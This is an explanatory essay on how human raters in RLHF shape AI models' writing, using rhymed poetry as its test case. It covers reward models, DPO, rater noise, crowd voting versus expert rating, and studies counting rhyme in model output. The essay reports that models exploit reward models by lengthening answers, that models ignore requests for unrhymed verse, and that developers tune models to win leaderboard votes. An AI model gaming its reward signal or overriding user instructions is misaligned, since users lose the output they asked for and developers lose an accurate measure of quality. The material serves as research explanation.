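# How human raters shape the writing style and literary judgement of AI models

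## How a rater's choice becomes a model's habit

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text. A model trained only to do this, called a base model, can continue a document in almost any style, from legal boilerplate to a limerick. Companies then tune it into an assistant, partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a company pays raters, also called annotators or labellers, to compare the model's answers and say which is better, then trains the model towards the kind of answer they are likely to prefer. Critics say the raters' tastes, for rhymed verse or for confident and polished prose, have become the models' fixed standard for good writing.

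Judging how far the critics are right requires evidence about real raters and real models. The process by which raters' choices could become a model's habits is easier to describe, because the main steps are public and the mathematics is short.

### One choice between two poems

In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert shows students two short poems about an optimistic goldfish that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o wrote from the same prompt in February 2025. One is in rhymed couplets and the other rhymes only occasionally. Lambert asks which is better, but there is no right answer. According to Lambert, developers turn to preferences when nothing can be marked correct.

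A rater sees the goldfish prompt with two poems of about equal merit, one rhymed and one in free verse (poetry without regular metre or rhyme), and clicks on the rhymed one. The click adds one entry to a file of preference data, containing the prompt, the winning poem and the losing poem. The entry doesn't record why the rater chose that poem. The rater may have liked rhyme, or one image in the third line, or may have been tired and taken the poem on the left. The entry also records little about how strongly the rater preferred it. Some early projects let raters mark how much better one answer was on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that developers still reduced the mark to a win or loss for training. A win shows only that the rater chose the poem over the other one, not that the poem is good.

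By the time the rater sees the two poems, earlier training has already fixed roughly how often the model rhymes. The base model learned to predict text, so it produced whatever mixture of verse forms its training text made likely after such a request. Supervised tuning then shifted that mixture by training the model to imitate example answers that people wrote. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented early case, InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote most of the example answers and also ranked the model's outputs. The supervised stage used about 13,000 prompts and the ranking stage about 33,000. Contractors ranked between four and nine outputs at a time, so one ranking of nine gave 36 pairs.

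### From choices to scores

Nobody can ask a rater about every poem the model will ever write, so developers train a stand-in. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, a score. The usual way to connect scores with choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here A and B are two responses to the same prompt, r(A) and r(B) are their scores, and P is the probability that a rater picks A. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability. A score gap, r(A) − r(B), of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. The gap equals the natural logarithm of the odds that the rater picks A. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

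The reward model predicts which of two responses a rater will prefer from the difference between their scores, so adding ten points to every response on a prompt changes no prediction. A score therefore has no meaning as an absolute grade. It summarizes which responses raters preferred over others. Lambert's lecture lists helpfulness, tone, format, length and taste as factors in the score, along with the rater's culture and the interface the rater used.

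A single choice by a rater barely changes the reward model, but thousands of similar choices raise the score it gives to whatever the preferred answers had in common. If raters chose rhymed poems more often, features that go with rhyme get a higher score, even on prompts no rater saw. This matters because the next stage, policy optimisation, can run without human raters. For InstructGPT, this stage used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

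### What the optimum looks like

Left to chase the score alone, a model would drift into whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the model as it stood after supervised tuning, which they call the reference policy. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model seen as a set of probabilities over possible responses.) The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The resulting problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

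π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In this formula, x is the prompt and y is a possible response. π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the reference policy gives that response, and π*(y | x) is its probability after ideal tuning. r(x, y) is the reward model's score. β (beta) is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so a small β lets the tuned model move further from it. Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Some papers define β inversely, so that a large value means stronger pressure toward high reward scores, and β values from different papers may not be directly comparable.

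Z(x) drops out when two responses are set side by side, and what is left is easy to use:

new odds of A against B = old odds × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

In an invented example, raters choose the rhymed poem 60% of the time when two poems are otherwise equal. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the score gap is the natural logarithm of 1.5, which is 0.405. If 30% of the reference policy's poems rhyme, its odds of rhyming are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The share of rhymed poems after tuning depends heavily on β.

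| Penalty strength β | Factor on the odds of rhyming | Share of poems that rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | none | 30% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 49% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 76% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 96% |

The raters in the example are close to indifferent, choosing the unrhymed poem four times in ten. At β = 0.1, however, the tuned model nearly always rhymes, because dividing the gap by 0.1 before taking the exponential raises the odds of 1.5 to the tenth power. The optimisation turns the raters' slight preference into a near-rule.

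The 60% is not a target for how often the model should rhyme. At β = 1, the model would end at 60% only if it had started at 50%. Since it started at 30%, it rhymes less often than the raters choose rhyme. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that even a reward model that captures human preferences perfectly leaves the tuned model with the wrong proportions, because the penalty pulls it towards the reference policy's own leanings. With no penalty, if 51% of people prefer one answer, reward maximisation gives that answer every time. The paper calls this preference collapse. It is one way to reach mode collapse, in which a model narrows to a few kinds of output when many would do.

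Real poems differ in more than rhyme, so their scores depend on other qualities too. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies models' habit of agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, but its theorems cover any trait that a response either has or lacks. If tuning pushes the model only gently toward high scores, a trait spreads when responses that have it score higher on average than responses that lack it. If tuning pushes hard, the average matters less and the very highest scores matter more, so a few free-verse poems with exceptional scores could in principle make the model rhyme less. How far a trait can spread also depends on how common it was before tuning. A model that already rhymes in 99% of its poems can hardly rhyme more, and a model that never rhymes won't start, because tuning only multiplies the probabilities of responses the model could already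 give. A strong habit after tuning is therefore weak evidence on its own that the raters caused it, since the model may already have had it.

Besides weakening the penalty, another way to apply pressure is to draw several answers, score them all and keep the best, which Shapira and colleagues call best-of-N selection. In the invented example, where rhyme is the only difference between poems, best-of-N keeps a rhymed poem whenever at least one turns up. That happens 76% of the time with four drafts and 97% with ten. The size of the raters' preference doesn't matter here, so 51% would have the same effect as 60%. Repeated training also adds pressure. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3 went through six rounds of selection and tuning, with the best models from one round seeding the next. If each of six rounds took the previous model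 as its reference and applied the same gap at a mild β of 1, the invented model's share of rhymed poems would rise from 30% to 83%.

### The shortcut that DPO takes

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model. Their trick is to turn the formula for the optimal policy around, so that it gives the score in terms of the policy:

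r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

A response's score is β times the logarithm of how many times more likely the response is under the model in training than under its reference model, plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so the shared term cancels and the two models are enough to predict the rater's choice. Developers can then train the model directly on the file of choices. Each update makes the winning response more likely and the losing one less likely, with most weight on the pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round.

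DPO still depends on the raters' choices. If it is trained on the 60% choices from the invented example, with β at 0.1, ideal training converges where the change in log-odds times 0.1 equals 0.405, which gives the same 96%. The result also still depends on the reference policy. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a 2026 review, notes that DPO's implied score is undefined for a response to which the reference gives no probability and unreliable where that probability is very small. If supervised tuning has nearly eliminated free verse, preference data will have trouble bringing it back.

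### Errors that cancel and leans that don't

Raters often disagree. In the InstructGPT project, any two of them agreed on about 73% of comparisons. Some kinds of disagreement, though not all, keep any one rater's taste from mattering much.

Suppose half the raters choose the rhymed poem 60% of the time and the other half choose it 40% of the time. The pooled share is 50%, so the score gap is zero and rhyme gets no extra reward. Random variation also shrinks as the number of choices grows. If raters have no lean, the share of wins for rhyme will typically miss 50% by about five percentage points over 100 independent choices, and by about half a point over 10,000. But a lean that most raters share remains, so if the true share is 60%, more choices only bring the measured share closer to 60%.

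Careless clicks weaken the raters' lean but don't change its direction. If one label in five flips at random, the 60% share becomes 56% and the score gap drops from 0.405 to 0.24. At β = 0.1, the model still ends up rhyming 83% of the time. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) found a similar pattern in real data. It flipped labels at random in four public preference datasets and trained reward models on the result. With 30% of labels flipped, the models still reached between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy, and their predictions moved towards 50% without reversing. So random error mostly makes a reward model less confident, and optimising against that model can still give the language model a strong habit.

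In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) consider a less obvious shared bias: long stretches of distressing work might shift raters' choices in a common direction. If 20% of comparisons came from raters in that condition, and it moved their choices by 15 percentage points, the pooled share would go from 50% to 53%. That shift looks negligible, but it corresponds to a score gap of about 0.12, which at β = 0.1 more than triples the odds of the favoured response. They say that these numbers are illustrations and that nobody has measured the effect in real preference work. Their arithmetic on group hiring is useful whether or not the hypothesis is right. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and choices within a group have a modest correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much independent information as 48 separate people. Hiring more raters from the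 same few vendors therefore gives less averaging than the headcount suggests.

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) tests the effect of a shared lean of known size. Every response in its dataset ended with a signature, and its 60 simulated raters on average favoured names of one gender and one race. Their average lean was about 1.0 on the scale of score gaps, two and a half times the gap in the rhyme example. DPO took a model that began with an even split and raised its probability of using the favoured kind of name to 0.96. (The match with the 96% above is a coincidence.) Because the raters were simulated, the result confirms the mechanism but does not show how strongly real raters favour anything, including rhyme. The paper proposes correcting for such leans with a separate bias term for each rater, but it is impossible to tell from choices alone whether a taste that everyone shares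 is a bias or a fair judgement of merit.

The InstructGPT experiments hint at how much raters' preferences overlap. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the fifth group's preferences with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the raters who had supplied the training data. Most of what the models learned therefore carried over to new raters. Some of that is surely competence, since raters can recognize the same wrong answers, and some may be shared taste. The raters had also passed the same screening and read the same instructions.

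### Other ways in for a rater's standards

Someone's idea of good writing can also enter through the example answers, which come before the comparisons and shape the reference policy itself. If the contractors who wrote poems for supervised tuning mostly wrote rhymed quatrains, the reference policy might rhyme 50% of the time instead of 30%, and the mild setting of β = 1 would then produce rhyme 60% of the time instead of 39%. Anyone who looked only at the preference data would miss this effect.

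OpenAI chose its InstructGPT contractors partly by how often their rankings matched those of its own researchers, with a rough cut-off at 75% agreement, so the researchers' tastes influenced who became a rater. Written instructions also shaped the raters' judgements. For the final evaluations, OpenAI asked for "writing in clear language" and warned against long or rambling answers. In borderline cases, it suggested that raters ask "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant"? That is a sensible test for an email about a refund, but it would seem to favour poems that are tidy and instantly clear, though nobody appears to have tested this.

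Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there were too many factors to say, then listed possibilities. They suspected that this was partly because they had instructed raters to reward "epistemic humility", which led raters to favour answers that hedged, and that the reward model learned this preference. They ran no experiment to test this explanation. Since the usual complaint is that machine prose is too assertive, the hedging suggests that what raters reward depends a good deal on what they are told to reward.

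Increasingly, another model chooses between the two poems. Rafailov and colleagues describe how this worked in 2023, when developers had a model already tuned on human feedback produce new preference data, with a written rubric as the only new human input. Human standards can influence such a judge through both the rubric and the earlier choices used to tune it. An AI judge's errors may also lack the randomness that lets human errors cancel out. *ABC-Align* (2026) includes a simulation of a biased artificial teacher whose scoring has a fixed tilt and no random noise. The stronger the tilt, the more of its labels depart from the true preferences. Repeated judgments from such a teacher would all have the same tilt, so averaging them would not remove it.

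Training methods have changed since InstructGPT. Lambert and Timbers describe a pattern that spread among leading developers in 2026, in which a company trains several specialist models, often ten or more, and then trains one general model to match their word-by-word probabilities. The general model can pick up a tendency that preference training gave one of the specialists, even though no rater ever compared the general model's answers. Outsiders don't know how much of the preference data behind current models comes from people and how much from AI judges. Lambert adds that outsiders cannot check whether a finished model reflects the instructions its raters received, because the companies that train the leading models don't publish the raters' choices and usually don't publish the instructions either.

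## Four explanations of the style

Because the companies keep their raters' choices private, outsiders have had to infer the causes of the style from the models' writing. They mostly describe the same habits: verse in rhymed quatrains, long answers with bold headings and bullet points, a confident tone and an uplifting close. They disagree about the cause. Some blame the raters' taste, some blame the training process, some think most people simply like the style, and some doubt that the raters had any real preference to pass on.

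### Raters who don't read poetry

The fullest argument about rhyme comes from Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist whose experiments with language models include fiction samples from GPT-3 in 2020. When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, Branwen was surprised that it could rhyme fluently for line after line, which earlier models had not managed convincingly. The surprise wore off as the poems piled up. Nearly all of them were quatrains with end rhymes, very regular lines and a vaguely cheerful ending, and neither instructions nor examples did much to move ChatGPT off the pattern. Jan Leike, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, denied that the company had done anything special to teach it rhyme. Branwen therefore proposed a cause that nobody had intended:

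1. Some of OpenAI's customers, Branwen included, were playing with poetry, so poems turned up among the outputs that raters compared.
2. Most raters are not poetry readers. Any literate English speaker can tell whether two lines rhyme, but judging unrhymed verse is much harder, and most people dislike it anyway. Raters take the easy route and favour the rhymed poem.
3. The reward model learns that rhymed poems win, but it learns this crudely. Language models read text in chunks of letters called tokens, which don't show how a word sounds, so the reward model recognizes only the rhymes that the base model has already memorized.
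4. Tuning pushes the language model towards verse that is sure to score well, which means quatrains built on familiar rhymes. The reward model scores each poem separately, so the language model loses nothing by writing the same kind of poem every time.
5. The habit grows strong enough to override a direct request for free verse.

Tokenization explains why ChatGPT rhymed almost without fault but failed to understand a simple pun. When Branwen gave it one, it offered six different explanations, all wrong. A model can rhyme well by sticking to rhymes it has memorized, which makes it look like a better poet than it is.

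The claim about raters combines two ideas, that rhyme is easy to judge and that people like it. Ease of judging would help raters tell a neat couplet from a clumsy one. But a rater who cannot judge free verse might choose at random between a rhymed poem and an unrhymed one, and random choices would teach the reward model nothing about rhyme. For the model to learn to prefer rhyme, raters must also dislike free verse or take a rhyme that works as a sign of quality. Both are plausible, but Branwen offers no measurements of how raters chose between poems.

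If the argument is right, a base model should write a wider range of verse than the chatbot made from it. Raters who see two versions of a poem that differ only in rhyme should tend to pick the rhymed one, and regular readers of poetry should do so less often.

Branwen also predicted that Claude would keep the range of its base model. Its developer, Anthropic, used a method called constitutional AI, in which a model compared answers against a written list of principles. Branwen reasoned that the principles were neutral about verse and that the text for these comparisons probably contained no poems. Claude did seem better at varied verse. In a later summary, *Generative AI mode collapse*, Branwen still found the prose of Claude 2 and 3 less off-putting than ChatGPT's, though it had much the same assistant's manner.

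That fits the prediction, but it is a weak test. In its 2022 paper on the method, Anthropic used AI judgements for harmlessness but kept human raters for helpfulness. A request for a poem surely falls under helpfulness. Branwen also acknowledged that Claude might have had less rated text to learn from. A better test would tune two copies of one base model on the same prompts, one on raters' choices and the other on written principles.

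Branwen has since made the argument harder to refute. According to Branwen's later summary, companies use ChatGPT so widely to write and rate training text that even models without RLHF imitate it. This is probably true, but it means that a model that rhymes compulsively without having had raters would not count against the theory. In another essay, *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, Branwen attributed the trouble with unrhymed verse to tokens interacting with RLHF "and/or rater biases", which leaves open whether the raters' taste is needed at all.

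### Training that overshoots

Someone could accept most of this and still think Branwen puts too much of the blame on the raters. In the invented example of rhymed and unrhymed poems, strong tuning turned a 60% preference into a model that rhymed 96% of the time, even though the reward model had recorded the preference exactly. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) argues that real reward models record preferences less accurately.

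"A Long Way to Go" examined three datasets and found a mild preference for length, with the longer answer winning between 56% and 63% of the time. The people who made those choices presumably had other reasons too, such as accuracy or clarity, but the reward models learned little from most comparisons and scored the two answers almost equally. When a reward model strongly favoured one answer, it was usually the longer one, even when people had chosen the shorter. Tuning then raised the score in the easiest way, by making answers longer. A reward based on length alone reproduced most of the apparent improvement.

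The same process could apply to rhyme, bold type or a confident tone, if the feature is easy to detect and slightly more common in winning answers. Singhal and colleagues made the case only for length, so extending it to other features is a guess, though a natural one. They also grant that length may be fair to reward, since a longer answer can hold more information.

Only one of their three datasets used choices made by human raters. Another used upvotes on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and for the third, researchers prompted a model to write better and worse answers on purpose. The longer answer won most often in the artificial dataset and least often in the one with human raters, so a preference for longer answers can evidently arise without anyone's taste in prose.

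Some habits are hard to trace to raters' taste. *Generative AI mode collapse* lists an inability to produce random numbers among the side effects of tuning, and raters are unlikely to strongly prefer one number over another. Training offers a simpler explanation. If the reward model scores one answer at a time, it cannot reward variety across answers or penalize a model for always giving the same "random" number.

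If training is the main source of the style, the reward model should favour a feature more strongly than the raters did, and the feature should become more common as tuning pressure rises. Hiring poets as raters might not help much, because the reward model could learn to reward whatever surface feature their choices had in common. However, *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) offers some evidence that better data about writing can produce a better judge of writing. It reports that reward models trained on edits of machine-written prose judged pairs of texts better than GPT-4o and leading general-purpose reward models did. This result does not show how a language model would behave after hard tuning against such a judge.

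### What if readers like it?

A defender of the style can argue that it is what people said they liked, so neither the raters nor the training is at fault. The closest thing to this defence comes from LMArena, which began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a company called Arena. Visitors to its site type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. These votes determine a public ranking.

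LMArena argues that everyone should be able to contribute preferences because they are subjective and diverse. The company considers it an advantage that its voters are volunteers, who ask their own questions, vote out of interest and need not vote when unsure. It says some are specialists "you can't hire through labeling firms". *Chatbot Arena*, a paper by Chiang et al. describing the platform after about 240,000 votes, reported that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters.

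Turning this into a defence of the style takes one more step, which LMArena itself does not take. If most people prefer firm, neatly formatted answers and poems that rhyme, a critic who calls this a bias is ranking a minority's taste above the majority's. Readers who like free verse can ask for it, but a general-purpose assistant has to suit the general public. If this view is right, people who have never rated anything should choose the familiar style in blind comparisons and still choose it after months of use. LMArena's voters are not the paid raters behind RLHF, so their votes are only indirect evidence about those raters. But if both groups prefer the same style, the conditions of paid rating become a less likely explanation for the preference.

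Surge AI, which supplies AI developers with human judgements and training data, thinks the votes are close to worthless. It argues that visitors skim for a couple of seconds and pick whatever looks impressive, so a developer can climb the ranking with longer answers, bold headings and emojis. Surge examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. One voter preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area.

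The 52% is hard to interpret because Surge does not explain how it picked the votes or how often its judges agreed with one another. Voters can also call a tie, so even a thoughtful voter and a thoughtful judge might often differ. The cake pan example is a better argument, since a vote for a false answer is a mistake by the voter's own standards. As The Next Web (2026) explains, Arena's ranking reflects whether people prefer an answer, not whether it is correct. But a vote for a rhymed poem is not a mistake in the same way, so examples of factual errors are weak evidence about literary taste.

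Surge AI makes a different argument about writing, that confident prose and polished formatting make a strong first impression, while coherence, restraint and originality take longer to judge. It describes machine-written stories in which a character sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair, an inconsistency that casual readers miss. To get slower judgements, Surge had professional writers, including poets and screenwriters, make more than 5,000 blind comparisons. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick came 34th out of 35 in the resulting ranking, *Hemingway-bench*. Surge says that Meta had tuned a version of this model specifically to win Arena votes, although the writers may have judged a different version.

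Defenders of crowd voting could answer that Surge chose its judges partly by their scores on its own platform, so the ranking reflects the taste of one trained group. That is fair, but it does not answer the point about time. If ordinary readers changed their minds after reading the same two stories slowly, their quick votes would not have reflected their own taste. The two sides could test this without experts by giving the same voters more time.

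They also differ over what counts as improvement. In *Our response*, a reply to critics of its testing rules, Arena estimated that a developer who tries 50 unreleased variants gains only about 11 rating points by luck, and that this gain fades as new votes arrive. It argued that any sizeable gain has to come from a substantially better model. By "better", Arena means that voters like the model more, a measure that Surge rejects.

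LMArena and Surge AI both have a financial interest in the answer. LMArena (2026) said in a funding announcement that it sells evaluations to AI labs and other businesses, and that its annualized revenue from them passed $30 million in December 2025. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that this figure had reached $100 million by June, and UA.News' *Arena raises $200M at a $3.1B valuation* reported that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion by October. LMArena's business depends on developers believing that votes measure something worth paying for, while Surge profits if they believe that good judgement is scarce. Surge advertises generalist and expert raters for labs' evaluations, and it promotes its training data on the same page as its writing ranking. It would be useful for someone who sells neither crowd votes nor expert ratings to repeat the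 comparison between them.

### Choices with no preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that a rater's click often does not record a preference, although the dispute over crowds assumes that it does. Their paper *Position*, for the machine-learning conference ICML, draws on sixty years of survey research. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave close to random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers non-attitudes, opinions that people give to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, but do not hold. Other people form a preference only when asked, and build it from whatever stands out at that moment. Raters may also understand the question differently, so that "helpful" means informative to one and comforting to another.

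This would plausibly apply to the goldfish poems. A rater who has never thought about poetry still has to choose, and picks the rhymed poem because rhyme stands out. If the same rater saw the poems a month later in the opposite order, or with an instruction to reward originality, something else might stand out and lead to a different choice. The preference data would show a clear win both times, and the reward model would learn from both as if they expressed a settled taste. This is an inference from other kinds of rating, since Ghafouri and colleagues' evidence concerns chatbot conversations and harmful requests. It includes a person who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

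They do not think every choice is like this. When one answer is clearly better, they accept that raters probably have stable preferences. They also accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of settings has a weak preference that developers could reasonably train on.

Instability alone cannot produce a style, however, because random choices cancel out. Unstable choices affect style only if they lean the same way, as they would if the same feature caught most raters' attention. Ghafouri and colleagues found a bias of this kind in ratings of harm, where the less consistent raters gave milder scores, but they have no comparable result for writing.

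They also consider whether the inconsistency is carelessness, but note that it persisted among raters who passed attention checks. They answer proposals for a more elaborate statistical model of rater error by arguing that different kinds of unstable response need different treatment. They say developers should discard or discount an answer with no preference behind it, but ask a better question when the preference depends on how the question is put. They say it is still unknown whether removing inconsistent raters would produce better reward models.

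If their argument holds for poetry, many raters would reverse their choice when shown the same pair again or in a different order. If the preference for rhyme came mainly from these raters, it should shrink once researchers excluded their choices. If it remained, that would support Branwen's explanation or that of the defenders of popular taste.

### Where the explanations part

Most of these explanations can be true together. Branwen's argument relies on tuning to turn a preference into a compulsion, so it depends partly on what Singhal and colleagues describe. It is also compatible with the idea that raters' choices are unstable, because raters who fall back on rhyme when they have no better way to decide are forming a preference on the spot.

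Popular taste is harder to reconcile with the other explanations. If many of the raters' choices are unstable, counting them does not reveal what the public wants. If tuning exaggerates their preferences, popular taste cannot justify the result, because people who mildly like rhyme have not asked for a model that almost always rhymes. A reader may enjoy one rhymed poem and be sick of rhyme by the twentieth, but raters who compare two poems at a time have no way to report this.

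One point of disagreement is whether the habit exists before feedback training. Branwen thinks base models write much better than the chatbots built on them, and the argument that raters are responsible for the habit depends on something similar being true of verse. Base models could still have a mild form of the habit, which feedback training then amplifies. But if a base model rhymed as often as its chatbot, the training text would be the more likely source. If the habit first appeared when the model learned from example answers, the company's contractors might still be responsible, as writers of those answers rather than as raters.

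The explanations also differ on what raters reward. Branwen expects raters to like rhyme itself, at least if they don't read poetry, and defenders of popular taste expect the wider public to like it too. Ghafouri and colleagues' argument implies that this preference would appear or disappear depending on the order of the poems and the wording of the instructions. If Singhal and colleagues are right about length and the same holds for rhyme, raters could choose poems for many reasons and favour rhyme only slightly.

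To tell whether training copies that preference or exaggerates it, researchers could compare how often raters choose rhyme when the poems are otherwise equal, how strongly the reward model prefers it, and how often the model rhymes before and after tuning. If raters strongly prefer rhyme and the reward model matches them, that would support Branwen. If raters prefer it only slightly but the reward model prefers it strongly, that would suggest training exaggerates the preference.

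No measurement can settle who should set the standard of quality. LMArena lets anyone who votes set it, while Surge relies on professional writers it selects. Branwen's complaint makes sense only if people who know poetry have some authority over it. Ghafouri and colleagues would first want to know whether any of these judges give consistent answers when asked to judge the same work again.

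## Unrhymed poetry as the test case

Rhyme is a convenient test of these explanations because a program can count rhymes and a user can ask for a poem without them. A model that writes couplets when asked for free verse has failed to follow an instruction, however good the couplets are. The same check works for blank verse, which has a regular metre but doesn't rhyme. Much of the published evidence concerns GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. Both are long out of date, but Branwen and other critics formed their view of the raters while using them.

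### What ChatGPT wrote

Walsh, Preus and Gronski (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for poems in 24 forms or styles, on about 40 subjects and with three wordings of the request, which produced 2,880 poems from each model. They compared these with 3,692 poems from the websites of the Poetry Foundation and the Academy of American Poets, two literary organisations that label many of their poems by form. Some poems carry more than one label, so the comparison set has 3,874 pairs of poem and form. A program then used a pronouncing dictionary to find rhymes at the ends of lines.

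About 90% of the poems from each model had at least one end rhyme, compared with 65% of the human poems. This measure is crude because one accidental rhyme is enough to include a 36-line poem. The share of lines that rhymed is a better measure, and it was 64% for GPT-3.5, 65% for GPT-4 and 29% for the human poets. Walsh and colleagues also read a sample by hand and found a pattern of end rhyme in over 80% of the models' poems and about half of the human ones.

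Some of this gap comes from the choice of poems. The models wrote equal numbers of poems in every form, including limericks and ballads, which are supposed to rhyme. Free verse, blank verse and prose poems made up about 28% of the human collection but only 12.5% of the requests. On the other hand, sonnets made up 22% of the human collection and 4% of the requests. Walsh and colleagues also warn that the two websites favour prestigious and canonical poetry. A collection that included greeting cards and hobby poets would presumably rhyme more, and might look more like ChatGPT's poems.

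Results within a single form don't depend on the mix of forms. Aubades (poems about dawn) and pastorals don't have to rhyme, but every one the models wrote had at least one end rhyme. When asked for a limerick about social commentary, GPT-4 wrote five four-line stanzas in rhymed couplets. Walsh and colleagues describe rhymed iambic quatrains as a default that the models sometimes used even when the prompt asked for something else.

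Walt Whitman is a harder test, because his long lines neither rhyme nor fall into quatrains. In *Bits of Grass*, Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2023) asked three OpenAI models for 300 poems each in Whitman's style. Most came out as rhymed quatrains. When the researchers pointed this out in conversation and asked for something different, ChatGPT and GPT-4 usually wrote rhymed quatrains again. GPT-4 reproduced five of ten requested Whitman poems almost word for word, so it didn't lack knowledge of his work.

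Sawicki and colleagues then put 17 Whitman poems into GPT-4's prompt as examples, but only about a quarter of the results departed from the rhymed style. GPT-3 Curie, an older and smaller model, did much better after further training on Whitman's poems. The researchers trained a classifier to tell imitations from Whitman's own poems, with 50% equivalent to guessing. It scored 99.5% on GPT-4's imitations, even with the 17 examples, and 61.5% on Curie's. The prompts may have encouraged rhyme, because each included a summary of a poem by William Ernest Henley or Christina Rossetti, who generally rhymed, and a model that recognised the original might have drifted towards its form. But Curie worked from the same summaries, and the sample of its verse that Sawicki and colleagues print doesn't rhyme.

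Users ran into the same trouble. In a Twitter thread two days after GPT-4's release, Ladish (2023) complained that it kept rhyming even when told not to. Ladish got around this by first asking for a list of words that don't rhyme, then for a poem whose lines ended in those words. Someone replied that asking for "free verse" seemed to work too. GPT-4 could evidently write unrhymed lines, but it was hard to get them with an ordinary request.

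### Models after GPT-4

Heuser's *Cultural Collapse* (2025) extended the count to nine models from six developers, using 22 short prompts and 15,018 poems. Heuser's program classified a poem as rhymed if at least 40% of its lines rhymed exactly, a stricter rule than requiring one rhyme anywhere. On poems that human editors had already labelled, the program found 90% of the rhymed ones, and 88% of the poems it classified as rhymed had that label.

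When the prompt didn't specify whether to rhyme, every model rhymed between 93% and 99% of the time. The English-language poets in Heuser's historical sample never rhymed that often. Their rate stayed between 84% and 91% for three centuries, began to fall in the late nineteenth century and reached 4% among postwar poets. Two of the six prompts that left rhyme open asked for four-line stanzas or groups of two lines, which hints at traditional verse, but the others asked only for a poem, a long poem or a short poem.

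Heuser also asked the models for unrhymed verse in eight ways, including "Write a poem that does NOT rhyme", free verse, blank verse and the style of Whitman. On average, the models still rhymed 53% of the time, though the rate varied widely between developers.

| Models | Share of poems that rhymed after a request for unrhymed verse |
|---|---|
| Google's Gemini Pro | 88% |
| Allen Institute's OLMo 2 | 83% |
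| Anthropic's Claude (three models) | 50% |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT (two models) | 36% |
| DeepSeek | 31% |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 | 25% |

Some of these failures look like misunderstandings of the term "blank verse". Only the ChatGPT models reliably left out rhyme when the prompt used it, and Heuser suggests that the other models were less familiar with the form. A model that confuses blank verse with ordinary metrical verse will rhyme even if it has no strong tendency to do so. Failures on prompts that spelled out "does NOT rhyme" are harder to explain this way.

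The most recent large study, *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026), covers over 1.1 million poems from 16 open-weight models. It doesn't report how many of the poems rhyme, so it can't update Heuser's figures. Even counting only words at most two lines apart, each model used at least 9,800 different rhyming pairs. But the most common 1% of pairs supplied between 31% and 50% of the rhymes, compared with 12% in a sample of published human verse. The human sample had only 1,442 poems, and rhymes repeat more as a collection grows, so the true gap is probably smaller.

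This partly supports and partly corrects Branwen's account, in which tuned models stick to a stock of safe, memorized rhymes. The models do rely heavily on a few favourites, but their stock is large, and Matthews and Hamilton conclude that the repetition is a separate problem from whether a model can rhyme a wide range of words.

Nobody appears to have published a similar count for the leading commercial models of late 2026. Branwen's impression was that during 2024 ChatGPT went from never obeying a request for unrhymed verse to obeying about half the time, with setbacks along the way. After two more years of improvement, models may disobey such requests far less often. Even if so, it remains unknown whether the newest models still rhyme when the user expresses no preference.

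### The same models before tuning

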